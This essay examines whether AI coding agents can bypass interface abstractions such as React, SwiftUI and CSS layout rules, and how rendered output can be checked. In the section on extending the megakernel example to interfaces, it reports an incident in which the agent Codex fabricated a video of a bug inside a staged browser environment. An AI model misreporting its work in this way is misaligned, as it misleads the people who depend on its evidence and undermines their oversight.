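# AI agents, interface layout abstractions and the checking of rendered output

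## How interface code becomes pixels, and where an agent can act

A graphical user interface is the part of a program that people see and operate, including its text, buttons, menus and forms. Programmers usually describe the screen they want using layout systems and interface frameworks, and a browser or operating system works out where everything goes. CSS, the language that controls the look of web pages, contains the most familiar layout systems. React, a JavaScript library for web interfaces, and SwiftUI, Apple's framework for apps, work at a higher level. All of these are abstractions, layers that let a programmer state a result without giving the steps that produce it.

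People designed these layers of abstraction for other people. Much interface code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that write code, run it with tools, read the results and revise. These agents can also inspect screenshots of their own work. Some developers and researchers therefore argue that a capable agent needs the abstractions less and can work on the layer beneath. Others respond that inspecting the output, however thoroughly, cannot replace what the abstractions do. Following the dispute requires knowing how code becomes an image on the screen.

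### From component to pixels

Suppose an app has a toolbar with a title on the left and a Send button on the right. The button is 90 pixels wide and should sit 16 pixels from the right edge of the screen.

In React, the programmer writes the toolbar as a component, a function that returns a description of one piece of interface. According to React's *Render and Commit*, React calls the function to find out what should be on the screen, then changes the DOM (Document Object Model) to match. The DOM is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code and that programs can read and change. React changes only the elements that differ from the previous version, and the browser then paints the screen.

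A page written without React reaches the DOM more directly, because the browser builds the tree from HTML, the markup that lists a page's contents. Kosaka points out in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)* that this step never produces an error message, because the browser silently repairs malformed markup. The absence of an error is therefore very weak evidence that the toolbar looks right.

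The browser next applies the CSS rules to compute a style for every element, including its font, colour and margins. In the layout step, it uses the elements and their styles to give each visible element a box with coordinates and a size. On a screen 375 pixels wide, the left edge of the Send button is at 375 − 16 − 90 = 269. Laying out a whole page is harder. As Kosaka explains, the font size and line breaks determine a paragraph's height, which determines where the next paragraph starts, so a small change near the top of a page can move everything below it.

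The browser turns the boxes into an ordered list of drawing operations, then turns that list into pixels. Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture* divides the same work in Chrome into twelve stages, some of which the browser can skip. Scrolling, for example, doesn't have to trigger a new layout.

A programmer can enter this chain at several points. The lowest one in common use on the web is the canvas, a blank rectangle on which JavaScript draws shapes and text at coordinates the program supplies. Kosaka likens the browser's list of drawing operations to canvas code. A programmer who draws the toolbar on a canvas has to handle its layout, including the 269 and every line break, and the button has no element of its own in the DOM.

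Apple's platforms have a similar arrangement. In SwiftUI, the declarative layer, the programmer declares views, and Apple's *SwiftUI* describes controls that adapt to their context. Beneath it are the older frameworks UIKit (for the iPhone) and AppKit (for the Mac), in which the programmer creates view objects and updates them directly. An app can mix the layers. Apple's *UIKit integration* describes one wrapper that puts SwiftUI views inside a UIKit interface and another that puts a UIKit view inside SwiftUI. An agent could therefore write most of an app in SwiftUI and use UIKit only for a control that is hard to build in SwiftUI.

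### The button on other screens

One simple way to put the Send button at 269 is to write that number into the code. Another is to write the relation that produced it, in which the left edge equals the screen width minus 16 minus the button's width. The two look the same on the 375-pixel screen, but they put the button in different places on screens of other widths.

| Screen width | Button width | Left edge fixed at 269 | Left edge from the rule |
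|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 90 | 269, as intended | 269 |
| 320 | 90 | 269, runs 39 pixels off the screen | 214 |
| 375 | 130 (longer label) | 269, runs 24 pixels off the screen | 229 |
| 768 | 90 | 269, stranded 409 pixels from the right edge | 662 |

Translating the text into a language with longer words, or a user choosing larger text, is enough to cause the case in the third row, even on the same device.

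In CSS, "absolute" positioning takes an element out of the normal flow and places it by its distance from the edges of a containing box, so a developer need not write the coordinate 269. If the developer places the button 16 pixels from the right edge, it will follow that edge to 214 on the small screen. However, the button loses its relation to its neighbours. W3C's *CSS Positioned Layout Module Level 3*, which calls such schemes "powerful but easy to misuse", explains that CSS by default sizes and positions boxes in relation to each other so that nothing overlaps, whereas an absolutely positioned box has no effect on its siblings.

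The title and button can overlap on a narrow screen. If the title starts 16 pixels from the left and is 240 pixels wide, it ends at 256. On the wide screen, that is 13 pixels before the button. On the 320-pixel screen, the button starts at 214 and covers the last 42 pixels of the title. Flexbox, a CSS layout system, handles this case. W3C's *CSS Flexible Box Layout Module Level 1* lets a container's children grow to fill unused space or shrink to avoid overflowing it. If the title can shrink and the button keeps its full width, the title gets the remaining 198 pixels and wraps onto a second line.

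### The jobs an abstraction does

Abstractions serve several purposes, and an agent might make one of those purposes redundant without affecting the others.

Programmers most often describe the purpose of declarative code as saving mental effort. React's documentation illustrates this with a form. Imperative code gives the steps: when the user presses Submit, disable the text box, disable the button, show the spinner and hide the old error message. Declarative code describes how the form should look in each state and leaves the steps to React. The documentation compares the imperative style to telling a driver every turn, and the declarative style to giving a taxi driver the address. The declarative version of the form is longer, but it saves checking, because each new element in imperative code requires the programmer to go through the existing steps for anything they forgot to show or hide.

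A layout rule, such as the one for the flexbox toolbar, also encodes a relation that must hold on screens its author will never see. It saves effort too, but it would be worth having even for a programmer with unlimited patience, because it keeps working when the programmer is no longer there to adjust the layout.

Shared named components also help a team, because designers and engineers can talk about "the primary button" and change it in one place. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists following such conventions among the field's recurring difficulties, on the ground that teams can maintain idiomatic code. It makes a similar distinction in layout, between code that adapts to a resized window and code that fixes elements at their coordinates in one screenshot.

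Finally, someone may have to read and approve the code. They can compare "16 pixels from the right edge" with the design, but they have to guess where "269" came from, and may well guess wrong.

### Rendering as a function

A little notation keeps the rest of the argument straight. Write

image = R(code, environment)

where R is the whole process of rendering and the environment is everything outside the code that affects the picture: the width of the screen, the installed fonts, the language, the data on display and the state of the interface, such as whether a menu is open. For an animated page the moment of the screenshot belongs there too.

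React components are supposed to return the same output whenever they receive the same inputs. This rule covers only the first step from code to pixels, because a component's output doesn't determine which fonts the browser will find. The full image depends on both arguments of R.

Different code can produce the same image. The fixed button and the rule-based one look the same whenever W − w = 285, where W is the screen width and w is the button width, as with the 375-pixel screen and the 90-pixel button. Zhang and colleagues point out that a measure of visual fidelity (how closely a rendered page matches a target image) gives equal scores to two very different code structures that render to identical pixels, although one may be far harder to maintain.

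The same code also produces different images under different conditions. An example form in React's documentation has five visual states: empty, typing, submitting, success and error. Across three screen widths and two languages, that makes thirty combinations to get right, and user input such as an unusually long name adds more.

### Write, render, inspect, revise

A coding agent that works on interfaces can write a version, render it, inspect the result, revise the code and repeat the loop. Render feedback means giving the agent a screenshot, recording or measurement of what its own code displayed. The web suits this loop because the browser serves as both renderer and evaluator, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond NL2Code*. They write the revision step as a function of a reference image, a set of constraints in words, and the draft code. Render feedback adds a fourth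 input, R(draft, environment), for each environment the agent tries.

In practice, the loop is often simple. In *WebCoder* (2026), a project that trains agents for front-end work, the agent has a standing instruction to run a screenshot command before it finishes, open the image and read a small file of measurements. A text length of zero in that file means the app never appeared, and the list of broken images must be empty.

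*AnimWeb-Bench* (2026) includes a log of the agent Codex rebuilding an animated page from a video that shows the difference between the open and the closed loop. Given the video alone, the agent returned its first page without viewing it. Access to full-resolution frames of the video let it see the target more clearly, but it still couldn't see its own page. With render feedback, it repeatedly recorded its page, extracted frames, compared them with the original and revised the page.

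A still picture cannot show whether a button works. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-in-the-Loop*, therefore built an agent that runs each version in a real browser and replays a series of user actions on it, with a screenshot after each successful one. If an action fails, the system skips the rest, since a real user would be stuck there as well. A second model turns the differences from the reference into suggested fixes, and the agent edits the code. It starts each round from the best version so far, which need not be the latest. The score that picks the best version is an average of two parts:

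score = ½ (share of actions that succeed + visual similarity)

If action completion and visual similarity are weighted equally, a version that completes 8 of 10 actions and has a visual similarity of 0.7 scores 0.75. A revision that raises the similarity to 0.9 but breaks at the sixth action, after completing 5, scores 0.70, so the agent goes back to the earlier version. The equal weighting is a design choice, and with enough extra weight on appearance, the revision would have scored higher.

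### What decides that a screen is right

Every pass through the loop depends on an oracle, which is what software testers call whatever judges the output to be good or bad. An oracle may be a reference image, a test, a measurement or a person. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) define it as the part of a test that decides whether the output is correct, and call the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one the oracle problem.

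A decent oracle for the Send button is easy to write. A program can read the position of the button's right edge from the browser and compare it with the screen width. The fixed version fails because 359 is more than 320. This check is exact and takes almost no computation, but it would pass a button with white text on a white background. A person or a model looking at the screenshot would probably catch the white text but might miss an edge that is two pixels off.

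Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies, argue that the main question about any oracle is what justifies its verdict. The justification could be a written specification, such as "16 pixels from the right edge at every width", or an earlier version of the page. Comparing the page with an earlier version shows whether a button has moved, but not whether it was in the right place before. When a language model approves a screenshot, it may be relying on a specification in its instructions or only on how toolbars usually look. Just over half of the studies reached their verdicts without a specification. Mughal and Bilal did not measure which kinds of oracle make the most mistakes, but their argument explains why a model's approval establishes little by itself.

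Ordinary software tests can miss faults in interfaces. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that HTML, CSS and JavaScript can run without error and still produce an ugly page, a broken animation or a control that does the wrong thing. The tests can also be faulty. In *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, 12 of the recorded defects were in the oracles, which decide whether a test passes. One test had no expected result on file, so the test runner silently skipped it. The account calls a false pass the most dangerous output of an oracle, because the agent trusts it. The system's graphical battle screen had no automatic verdict, so the agent read 25 images and judged for itself.

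An agent can also check an interface by operating it as a user would. It can work from screenshots, the HTML or the accessibility tree, which is the browser's list of interface elements with their roles and names. *Build agent-friendly websites*, by Kulikowski and More, describes these as the three main ways agents view a site. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) divides the work between a coding agent, which changes the program, and a web agent, which then tests it in the browser against a list of actions and expected results. In one example, the web agent edits a title that should persist and finds that the old title has returned. It sends the coding agent a report with the actions and screenshots, then repeats the test with the same expectation after the repair.

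## The case for letting agents work below the abstractions

Programmers have always been able to write web pages directly against the DOM or work out the position of every button themselves. Most don't, because the work is slow and repetitive and people lose track of it. Coding agents have much less trouble with long, repetitive code, so some developers conclude that certain abstraction layers are no longer needed.

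Bien argues in *With LLMs Web Frameworks Become Irrelevant* that "Web frameworks solve human problems." They offer readable code and conventions that a team can share, both of which matter because one person types the code and another reads it. In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré take a similar view of graphics chip programming. They describe an abstraction as a "cognitive offloader", something programmers build when a problem is too complex to hold in their heads, and they think agents are taking over that job.

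Step by step, the argument for bypassing a layer runs as follows:

1. People made the layer to reduce the effort of writing and understanding code.
2. An agent doesn't need that help.
3. The layer has costs. It leaks, meaning that programmers still have to learn the details it was supposed to hide. It delays access to new features, brings in dependencies and hides state that someone may need to inspect.
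4. An agent or a person can check the finished result directly.
5. So the layer can go.

Premise 2 has some support even from people who reject the conclusion. Matt Webb, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks an agent in a loop will eventually solve a problem even if it has to rewrite everything "down to the silicon". Webb still wants good libraries, because he also wants the solution to come quickly and be maintainable.

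The conclusion follows only if the layer's sole purpose was to save effort, and a flexbox rule does more than that. The argument is therefore much stronger for some layers than for others. It also depends heavily on premise 4, because without the layer, only checking can stop a mistake from reaching the user.

### A GPU program built without its framework

Sul and Ré removed an abstraction layer in a program for GPUs, the chips that train and run most large AI models. GPUs run small programs called kernels. Each kernel does one well-defined operation, and a language model runs as a long sequence of them. Between each kernel and the next, the chip is partly idle while the first finishes and the second loads its data.

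*Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much kernel launches slow a small language model. The chip's memory speed would allow about 1,350 passes through the model per second, or 0.74 milliseconds each. With 7 launches in each of 16 layers and 5 microseconds lost per launch, each pass takes 0.56 milliseconds longer, which cuts the rate to about 770 per second.

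Their remedy was a megakernel, a single program that does the whole pass. Without the boundaries, though, the programmer loses the guarantee that everything a kernel needs is ready when it starts. Spector and colleagues, a team that included Sul and Ré, replaced the guarantee with counters, so that each piece of work waits until the right counter reaches a set value. To keep this manageable, they built an abstraction, an interpreter on the GPU that runs lists of instructions. The interpreter had seven kinds of instruction, all based on a common template. Even with this abstraction, Sul and Ré recall spending a couple of months on race conditions (bugs that depend on which part finishes first) and deadlocks (parts that wait for each other forever).

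In August 2026, Sul and colleagues at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, released a more complicated megakernel, this time without building a framework. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, describes the program, which is used to train mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token, a short piece of text, to a few out of hundreds of subnetworks. The subnetworks sit on different GPUs, and the megakernel moves data to and from them while calculations are running. On 512 GPUs it raised training speed from about 761 to 1,070 tokens per second per GPU, a gain of 41% over the company's previous system. In tests of a single layer, it ran up to 2.37 times as fast as the best public alternative.

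The agents needed a good deal of direction. According to Sul and Ré, an agent can write a fast kernel for one operation if someone tells it which low-level instructions to use and how to divide the work, but it couldn't produce a megakernel from a single prompt. The ideas behind the abstraction mattered as much as before, but the team put the abstraction into its prompts, "in an incomplete, messy form", where a year earlier it would have needed carefully designed C++ templates.

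The team also kept its oracle, which had several parts:

- **Reference implementations** are simpler programs whose answers the team trusts.
- **Numerical tolerances** set how far the new program's results may differ from the reference, since computers round numbers and a different order of operations gives slightly different results.
- **Expected profiles** are the team's sense of what a timeline of the chip's activity should look like, which helps it spot a program that gives the right answer too slowly.

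They conclude from this experience that a team can retire a layer only when it has an oracle that still works without that layer. Tests can easily depend on the layer being removed. A test that reads a component's internal state through React is useless without React, but one that reads the Send button's position from the browser still works. Sul and Ré would keep the abstraction where nobody knows what the oracle is.

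Sul and Ré also worry that ten teams with their own megakernels would have ten separate sets of problems, whereas teams that share a library all test the same operations and the benefit accumulates. They call themselves "a single, biased sample" because they removed abstractions in a field they knew deeply and can't tell whether an agent would fill the gaps as well for a beginner.

Other GPU programmers have had similar success with agents, though they haven't all removed the same layers. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports three awards, in a contest with 245 submissions, for kernels written entirely by agents. In *ASPL Agent V2*, McEwen and Zhang (2026) also have agents build megakernels, but give them a declarative language called STeP so that they can optimise parts separately and combine them later. Their process starts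 from reference code too, and a trustworthy reference may matter more to an agent's success than the absence of a framework.

### How far this carries to interfaces

A reference implementation is a very strong oracle because it gives an answer for any input. If f is the new kernel and g is the trusted version, a programmer can generate thousands of inputs x and require that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance. Speed is easy to measure as well, and Mixture-of-Kittens runs on one known type of hardware.

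A designer's picture of the toolbar is much weaker. It gives the correct output of R in one environment, 375 pixels wide with an English label, but doesn't specify the output for other widths or languages. An existing app is a better reference. A team that has an agent rewrite a working React app in plain JavaScript can render the old and new versions side by side in any environment, which gives it something close to g, although any faults in the old version will count as correct.

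For a new app, someone has to specify how the interface should be laid out, such as "16 pixels from the right edge at every width". A check for this would still work if the layout system were removed, so it meets Sul and Ré's condition. But it just moves the relation in the layout rule from the code to the test, and a person or an agent still has to think of it.

Checking the result directly is also harder when the agent supplies the evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking the agent Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced an interface bug. Codex named a change and made a video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had fabricated the video, using an artificial browser environment it had set up to show the failure.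 The next change it named was the right one, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver. Later models may be more reliable, but premise 4 requires a rendering from the real environment, and someone has to verify that the rendering came from there.

### Web frameworks

The web version of the argument depends most on the drawbacks of frameworks. React, Angular, Vue and Svelte all produce the same DOM, so, as Bien points out, a developer debugging any of them still has to understand the browser. Frameworks also bring in packages that someone ought to audit. Bien considers this a bigger problem with agents, because an agent adds packages on its own and people soon stop checking them.

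Agents seem to know the browser well. Lawson, who once worked on a browser performance team, would now probably give Claude Code a recording of a slow page and ask for improvements (*The asteroid currently hitting frontend web development*, 2026). Lawson has done this at work with good results.

Bien would have agents write directly for the browser. A list component takes about twenty lines, and the browser loads the files as written, with no build step. Custom elements, which let developers define their own HTML tags, replace framework components, and browsers now have built-in features for routing, dialogs and animated transitions. A templating library of a few kilobytes and about a hundred lines of state-management code fill the remaining gaps. Bien still expects teams to install a library for complicated widgets such as data grids.

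Agents also benefit from the browser's stability. Bien observes in *Agents Love The Web Platform's Backward Compatibility* that a DOM example from 2012 still describes today's browsers, so old and new training material agree. Documentation for two major versions of a framework conflicts, and an agent trained on both can't tell which version applies. But browsers also still support obsolete markup and old mistakes, so the agent has to know which working code is good practice.

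John Allsopp notes in Web Directions' *Stack Collapse* that React's support for view transitions, which animate the change from one view to another, was still experimental more than a year after browsers widely supported them. He thinks language models now provide the convenience that frameworks once did, and that the extra layers create more places for an agent to make mistakes. Some of his reviewers partly disagreed, warning that agents can struggle in "large sandboxes", and HTML, CSS and all the browser's programming interfaces make a very large one. Allsopp accepts that agents may need some kind of boundaries, and asks how little scaffolding would be enough.

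Some evidence supports the reviewers' worry. Viscomi (2026) writes in *Why Your Coding Agent Still Writes 2019 Web Code* that leading agents routinely produce hundreds of lines of outdated JavaScript for things that browsers now do themselves. A stable platform evidently doesn't stop agents from using it in outdated ways. Viscomi, who works on Google Chrome, draws on a skill (a set of instructions that an agent can load) that covers more than 200 web development tasks. Bien also relies on skills to keep an agent's code consistent. Much as in the megakernel project, conventions that used to be part of a framework move into the agent's instructions, which someone also has to write and maintain.

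An agent given few instructions may avoid frameworks. In *Will we care about frameworks in the future?*, Kinlan describes building about 17 tools with the Replit agent over a couple of weeks, during which he tried never to adjust its output. The agent used no frameworks except Flask, on the server side. It wrote plain Python and JavaScript and often duplicated logic on different screens, but the apps worked. Kinlan, who leads developer relations for Chrome, leaves open whether anyone will need frameworks in future. His tools were small, new and for his own use. Duplicated logic does little harm until someone has to change every copy, so his experience is better evidence about writing an app than about maintaining one.

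The Front-End Fire podcast episode *Do Frameworks Still Matter Anymore?* (2026) reports that DHH, the creator of Ruby on Rails, no longer writes code by hand and wouldn't necessarily recommend Rails for a new application. The hosts think frameworks still matter.

There are fewer measurements than opinions on this question. Lawson (2026), in *The AI cost of JavaScript frameworks*, complains that developers rewrite front ends in whichever framework is supposedly "better for agents" without any benchmarks, and so wrote one. The fastest option was htmx with Hono, two lightweight tools. This is consistent with the idea that heavy frameworks hinder agents, but it favours a lighter framework over a heavier one, which is a more modest conclusion than Bien's.

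### UIKit and hidden state

On Apple's platforms, developers complain more about hidden state. Fatbobman (2026), in *AI-Friendly Frameworks*, describes a growing view that UIKit suits coding agents better than SwiftUI. UIKit's view objects sit in a hierarchy and have constraints, which are relations such as a fixed distance from an edge. If the Send button ends up in the wrong place, an agent can look up its frame and constraints. In SwiftUI, the position depends on state, environment, identity and layout, so the agent may have to work backwards from what it sees on the screen. Fatbobman himself attributes the problem to missing verification tools rather than abstraction.

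Steve Troughton-Smith, an app developer who posts as stroughtonsmith, has found agents far better at building great UIKit and AppKit apps than great SwiftUI ones. He suggests this is because agents have more material to learn from for the older frameworks, which also have more rigid hierarchies. He thinks something like SwiftUI might never have shipped if agents like these had existed six or seven years ago. A developer who replied to him had seen models lose track of opening and closing braces in complex SwiftUI code and put too much business logic in the views.

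Layout abstractions also save less time when agents write the code. Bartlett (2025), in *2025: The Year SwiftUI Died*, argues that developers forgave SwiftUI's weaker performance and missing features because it was so much quicker to write than UIKit. Agents now write UIKit's verbose layout code, so much of that advantage has gone. Bartlett later described moving a production app's navigation from SwiftUI to UIKit to prepare for projects that included a trial run for a possible rebuild by agents.

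These reports come from developers' own projects, and some of the reasons they give may not last. The gap in training material will narrow as people publish more SwiftUI code. The ability to inspect a view is a more durable advantage, at least until Apple offers comparable tools for SwiftUI.

### Dropping frameworks and dropping layout rules

Bien and Allsopp want to remove React and its build tools, but both would keep HTML and CSS. Allsopp credits flexbox and grid with solving the layout problems that led developers to adopt frameworks such as Bootstrap, and he advises people to tell their agents to use grid. Bien counts container queries, which let a component adapt to the space around it, among the standards that make frameworks unnecessary. Both proposals would increase reliance on the CSS layout system. The developers who favour UIKit also keep layout rules, in the form of constraints.

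| Proposal | What goes | What keeps the Send button by the right edge at a new width |
|---|---|---|
| Drop web frameworks | React, Angular and their build tools | A CSS rule |
| Use UIKit instead of SwiftUI | SwiftUI's declarations | A UIKit constraint |
| Drop layout rules | Flexbox, grid and constraints | The agent's own layout code, or new coordinates for each width |

Saying that agents can drop layout rules is a much stronger claim than saying they can drop frameworks, and most complaints about frameworks don't support it. Flexbox comes with the browser, so developers don't have to audit a package or wait for React to be updated. Anyone who wants to remove it would have to show that an agent's own layout code works at least as reliably across screens, languages and text sizes. Pretext, a text layout library that its developer built outside CSS with AI agents, is a partial step towards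 such a test.

### The compiler analogy

If agents write low-level code in quantity, people will probably stop reading most of it. Supporters reply that hardly anyone reads the machine code that compilers already produce from programmers' code. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers programmers who at first checked the assembly code, a readable form of the processor's instructions, and gradually learned to trust the system. Dash thinks the same may happen with agents, and that teams would write specifications and enforce tests, including human tests for which a named person is accountable, instead of reading the code.

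Sul and Ré also compare agents to compilers, which reorder and rewrite code in ways that nobody on a team could identify. Programmers accepted this because the compiler was right more often than they were. Sul and Ré think that letting an agent translate at a higher level differs only in degree.

However, a programming language defines how a piece of source code should behave, and a correct compiler produces a program that behaves that way. If the program does anything else, the compiler has a bug, which someone can trace and fix, as Hans (2026) points out in *Understanding how software works*. A request in ordinary language has no such defined meaning. "Put a Send button on the right of the toolbar" allows both the button fixed at 269 and the one that follows the edge, so the agent has to choose.

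*Is AI the next layer of abstraction?* (Seemann, 2026) sets two minimum conditions for a precise abstraction. The translation to the layer below must be well defined, and it must be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Coding with a language model meets neither condition. Seemann concedes that older layers, including the C language, are vague in a few places, and that AI may well count as the next abstraction if the word is used loosely for whatever lets people do more with less.

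The best reply, which concerns determinism, comes from sklar.rocks. *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that a program's result has to be exact but the route to it does not, since there are countless correct ways to write the same program. This answer is good but limited. A team that keeps the agent's code needs the agent to succeed only once, and the code can then behave the same way on every run. But a perfectly repeatable agent would still have to choose between the two buttons. The more serious difference from a compiler is that the request is vague, and only a better specification or a better oracle can reduce that vagueness.

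An agent may have to make many such choices. Bleecher Snyder (2026), in *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, needed a server that would give out internet addresses consistently from several regions. He had several agents each build the entire system from an initial design, answered their questions, and asked new agents to compare the results. The builders had made many important decisions differently and without asking him. For example, they all had to handle the rare case in which a database reverts to an earlier state, and their solutions varied wildly. Bleecher Snyder wrote down the decisions that mattered and repeated the process twice before building the version he kept. He still considers Claude better than a compiler, because it can work on strategy, architecture and code together.

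His experience raises a problem for Sul and Ré's prediction that code will become disposable, while the specification and the oracle will be worth keeping. Each time a team regenerates its code, the agent again fills in whatever the specification leaves unstated. The Send button might follow the edge in one version and sit at 269 in the next, and both would pass a test on a 375-pixel screen. sklar.rocks recommends having agents turn working solutions into tested tools that give the same result on every call, which means the agents would build their own abstractions.

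## The case for keeping the abstractions

Fatbobman blames agents' trouble with SwiftUI on missing verification tools, and he wants developers to build those tools instead of giving up SwiftUI. In his view, whoever builds an abstraction that hides the details also has to provide new ways to observe and check the result.

Fatbobman's example is an app that shows its content to signed-in users and a login screen to everyone else. In SwiftUI this takes five lines, which match that description almost exactly. In UIKit the programmer usually has to create both screens, swap them and respond whenever the login state changes. He thinks the UIKit version is easier to debug but no simpler for an agent to write.

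### Modifier order and a rounding error

SwiftUI programmers adjust a view with a chain of modifiers. Each modifier wraps the result of the one before it, so the order matters, as Apple's *Configuring views* explains. Apple's example puts a title in an invisible box 100 points wide and then adds a border, which goes around the box. If the border came first, it would go around the text. Programmers often learn facts like this as dozens of separate rules, and Fatbobman thinks that agents, like people, struggle with them.

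He describes an article by Mihaela Mihaljević Jakić, *Modifier Order Is Matrix Order*, which replaces some of these rules with a model. The offset modifier moves a view, and two others rotate and scale it. Each of these modifiers corresponds to a matrix, and a chain of them to the product of their matrices. The modifier closest to the view acts first.

One dimension is enough to show this. Let x be a position measured from the point that scaling leaves in place. With semicolons separating the rows, an offset of t is the matrix T = [1 t; 0 1] and scaling by s is S = [s 0; 0 1]. Applied to the column (x, 1), the two possible orders give:

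Offset, then scale: ST sends x to s(x + t) = sx + st

Scale, then offset: TS sends x to sx + t

If a view starts at position 0, moving it by 10 and then scaling its position by 5 puts it at 50, while scaling first and then moving it puts it at 10. An agent that knows how these transforms combine can work out the result of a chain it has never seen.

Mihaljević Jakić then tested the model by rendering several chains to images and comparing pixel measurements with the predictions. The tests showed that SwiftUI first snaps the offset to the pixel grid, a rule the algebra didn't include, and that any later scaling magnifies the rounding error.

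Suppose that the display has one pixel per point and that snapping means rounding to the nearest pixel.

| Chain | Algebra alone | With snapping | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset 10.4, then scale by 5 | 52 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 2 pixels |
| Scale by 5, then offset 10.4 | 10.4 | 10 | 0.4 pixels |
| Offset 10, then scale by 5 | 50 | 50 | None |

When the offset comes first, the error is s × |round(t) − t|, which is at most s/2 pixels. For a button that grows by 10% when pressed, that is at most about half a pixel, which hardly anyone would notice. The error could matter in a drawing app that lets people zoom in very far.

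The algebra gives the expected answer for chains that nobody has rendered. Without it, nobody looking at a view at 50 would know that it should have been at 52. Measurement shows where the algebra is incomplete, although someone who tested only whole-number offsets, as in the last row, would never have discovered the snapping.

Measurements also apply only to the conditions in which they were made. *How SwiftUI Animates, and Where It Is Not Like UIKit* (2026), a later article on Mihaljević Jakić's site, compares two ways of moving a dot across a view in half a second. They look the same on screen but work differently underneath. The first explanation the author received was true on one platform and false on the other, and only measurements on a Mac, two simulators, a real iPhone and a real iPad revealed this.

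The matrix model also leaves out layout. Fatbobman points out in *Demystifying SwiftUI’s .ignoredByLayout()* that moving, rotating or scaling a view changes how it looks but by default doesn't affect its container's layout. If the Send button is scaled to twice its size, the title stays where it was and may be partly underneath the button, so an agent could predict every pixel of the button correctly and still produce a broken toolbar.

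A developer who prefers UIKit could fairly reply that pixel measurements work just as well there. The measurements would also still work if SwiftUI were removed, as Sul and Ré require of an oracle. Fatbobman's case for SwiftUI therefore depends on checks that take advantage of declarative code.

### Checks at SwiftUI's own level

Fatbobman wants those checks to be deterministic. He argues that asking a second language model to approve the work of the first uses "new uncertainty to vouch for old uncertainty". A compiler or a test gives a definite answer to a specific question. For the login example, three tests would be enough: the login screen appears when the user is signed out, the content appears when the user is signed in, and the login screen returns after the user signs out. These expectations differ from app to app, so someone has to write them down.

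A tool can apply general rules to any project. SwiftFairy, which Nil Coalescing sells, reads SwiftUI code on the developer's own machine without running the app. It builds a partial map of the project's structure, compares it with a set of rules and gives the agent a list of problems, explanations and fixes. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same code always produces the same findings. According to Nil Coalescing's *SwiftUI Layout & Resizability*, the layout rules flag more than 110 issues, such as a fixed frame that stops text from wrapping, each at the line where it occurs.

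In a SwiftUI version of the toolbar, such a rule could flag a title with a fixed width of 240 points before anyone opened the app on a narrow screen. The agent wouldn't have to render every combination of width and language first. But the tool has no way to determine that the designer wanted the button 16 pixels from the edge, and a list of detectable issues doesn't show how often agents cause them or how much the tool improves their layouts.

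This kind of checking is easier with declarative code. In SwiftUI, the tool can recognise 240 as the width of a frame. In code that computes coordinates and draws on a canvas, the tool would have to work out what the 240 does. The bypass side can reply that UIKit constraints and CSS rules also show what each number is for, so a similar tool could check those. SwiftFairy is therefore better evidence for keeping some layout system than for keeping SwiftUI in particular.

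### Pooled testing

When many teams use the same framework, each benefits when the others find faults. *You can build it, but should you?* (Gureckis, 2026) makes this argument about online psychology experiments. Researchers used to build them with shared frameworks such as jsPsych, but can now ask an agent for a web page that runs the task. Gureckis has seen more and more students do this. But participants press the back button, reload the page halfway through, lose their connection or use an unexpected screen size, and some faults in timing and data storage appear only after thousands of sessions.

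A rough calculation shows how much sharing can help. Suppose a new program has 100 faults, each of which appears in one session out of 5,000, and a lab runs 200 sessions. The chance of meeting any particular fault is

1 − (1 − 1/5000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

so the lab can expect about four failures. If every lab has an agent write a new program, every lab can expect about four. Now suppose that 50 labs have already used a shared framework, and that its maintainers fixed each fault after the first report. About 14 of the 100 faults would remain, and the next lab could expect about half a failure.

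Interfaces probably need this sharing more than most programs do, because developers can't control where an interface runs. A team can choose the exact version of the environment its Rust or Python code runs in but, as nerdy.dev's *Why AI Sucks At Front End* observes, it can't choose the user's browser, window size, input device or preferences.

One answer is that agents will do the testing and auditing themselves. For example, an agent could simulate 10,000 sessions of an experiment without waiting for 50 labs. Gureckis grants that agents may be able to do all this work in a few years, but still considers it wasteful to find and fix the same faults in every program. A simulation also covers only behaviour that a person or agent thought to include. Sul and Ré admit that custom programs would lose the benefit of pooled testing, but they would keep a library's tests and the knowledge gained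 from it when they retire the library. Teams could then share a list of known failures instead of code, although each would still have to check its own program against it.

Sharing code also has a drawback, since a fault in a popular package affects everyone who uses it. Bien's proposal to drop web frameworks wouldn't end pooled testing, because every website would still use the browser's layout system. The argument from pooled testing is therefore much stronger against replacing flexbox than against replacing React.

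Gureckis also asks why anyone who has an agent rebuild the framework would stop there. The agent could also write a new web server, database and operating system for every study, but nobody seems eager to do that. Sul and Ré expect to reach a floor, where a layer is purely a contract and no longer saves anyone mental effort, but they don't yet know where it is. Flexbox may be close to that floor, since it is a published standard that developers expect different browsers to follow.

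### The September 2026 debate over frameworks

David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH) designed the web framework Ruby on Rails to settle many routine decisions by convention, so programmers don't have to configure each one. In June 2026 he said on the Ruby on Rails podcast that there had "never been a better time to use Ruby on Rails" and praised its stability, guardrails and conventions.

On 23 September DHH opened the Rails World conference with a different emphasis. He said his company, 37signals, had stopped writing code by hand in its normal work. It was also rebuilding its email service HEY, a prominent Rails app, as native apps with a server written in Rust. Norman reports in *What About Rails?* that Ruby made up only 3% of the code DHH had written that year. DHH's main reason was cost. Norman quotes him in *Hardly Promethean* as saying that the price of developing native apps "has gone to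 damn near zero".

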